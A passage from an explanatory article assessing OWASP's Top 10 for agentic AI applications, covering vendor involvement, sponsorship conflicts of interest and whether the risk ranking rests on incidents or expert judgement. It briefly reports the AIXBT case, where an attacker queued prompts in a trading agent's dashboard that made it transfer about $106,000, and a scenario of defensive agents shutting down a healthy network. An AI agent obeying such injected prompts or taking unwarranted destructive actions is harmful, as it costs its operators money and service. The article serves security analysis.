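- Products from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft refer to the threats guide or build it in.

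These claims are specific enough to be plausible, but they come from the people who did the work. The GoDaddy claim would be the most significant if confirmed, because running a service takes more commitment than citing a document. The companies' statements in OWASP's announcement are weaker. Matt Saner of AWS calls the company a contributor and says such frameworks offer "valuable insights", but he names no AWS product that uses the guidance. Saner also sits on the initiative's expert review board, as do two members of Microsoft's AI red team, so neither company is an independent judge.

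Some organizations outside the initiative use the list. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes it in an AI governance framework for financial companies. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* uses it to explain what the company's product does. Both suggest that the list has become a shared vocabulary, though they don't show that companies that follow it suffer fewer attacks.

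The project's funding is another reason for some caution. OWASP (2024) opened the project to sponsors because the foundation's resources were limited, and told companies that sponsorship could strengthen their reputation as thought leaders. OWASP says that sponsors get recognition but no special say in how the project runs. That addresses only part of the concern, because security vendors also supply people. Two of the core contributors to *Threats and Mitigations* came from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and Zenity's chief technology officer is on the review board. SAP, Del Rosario's employer, is listed among the supporters that provide expertise and resources.

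People who sell defences have a commercial reason to make a list of risks long and alarming, but the risks may still be real. Sellers often see attacks first, and a volunteer project without them would probably have far fewer experts.

### Incidents or judgement?

Sotiropoulos says that OWASP's list of AI agent risks was developed by combining real incidents and exploits with expert views, followed by a large public consultation. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* overstates the role of incidents when it says that the list comes from "real incidents, not theory".

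The co-signed post supports this more modest account. It names an incident for only six of the ten risks. It names none for insecure communication, cascading failures or misplaced human trust, which Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate with scenarios such as a false alarm that makes defensive agents shut down a healthy network. Some of the named cases, including EchoLeak, were demonstrations by researchers.

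The post also names no incident of identity abuse, though it could have cited one from March 2025. An attacker got into the control dashboard of AIXBT, an automated trading agent, and queued two prompts that made it transfer about $106,000 in cryptocurrency.

The post doesn't include counts of attacks or losses to support the order of the ten risks. Expert judgement is a reasonable basis for a list about such new systems, since good statistics would come only after more people were hurt. But a company shouldn't assume that ASI02 is more common or more expensive than ASI08 because it is listed earlier.

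### Late 2026

In 2026, the governance report reached version 2.01, and in November OWASP listed a second version of the guide to securing agentic applications. The project also introduced an Agent Control Standard, began publishing quarterly round-ups of exploits, and passed 30,000 members, according to OWASP. Del Rosario's title as co-lead isn't enough to credit him with any of these developments.

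The 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, giving more weight to the problem that had led OWASP to create a separate group for agents.
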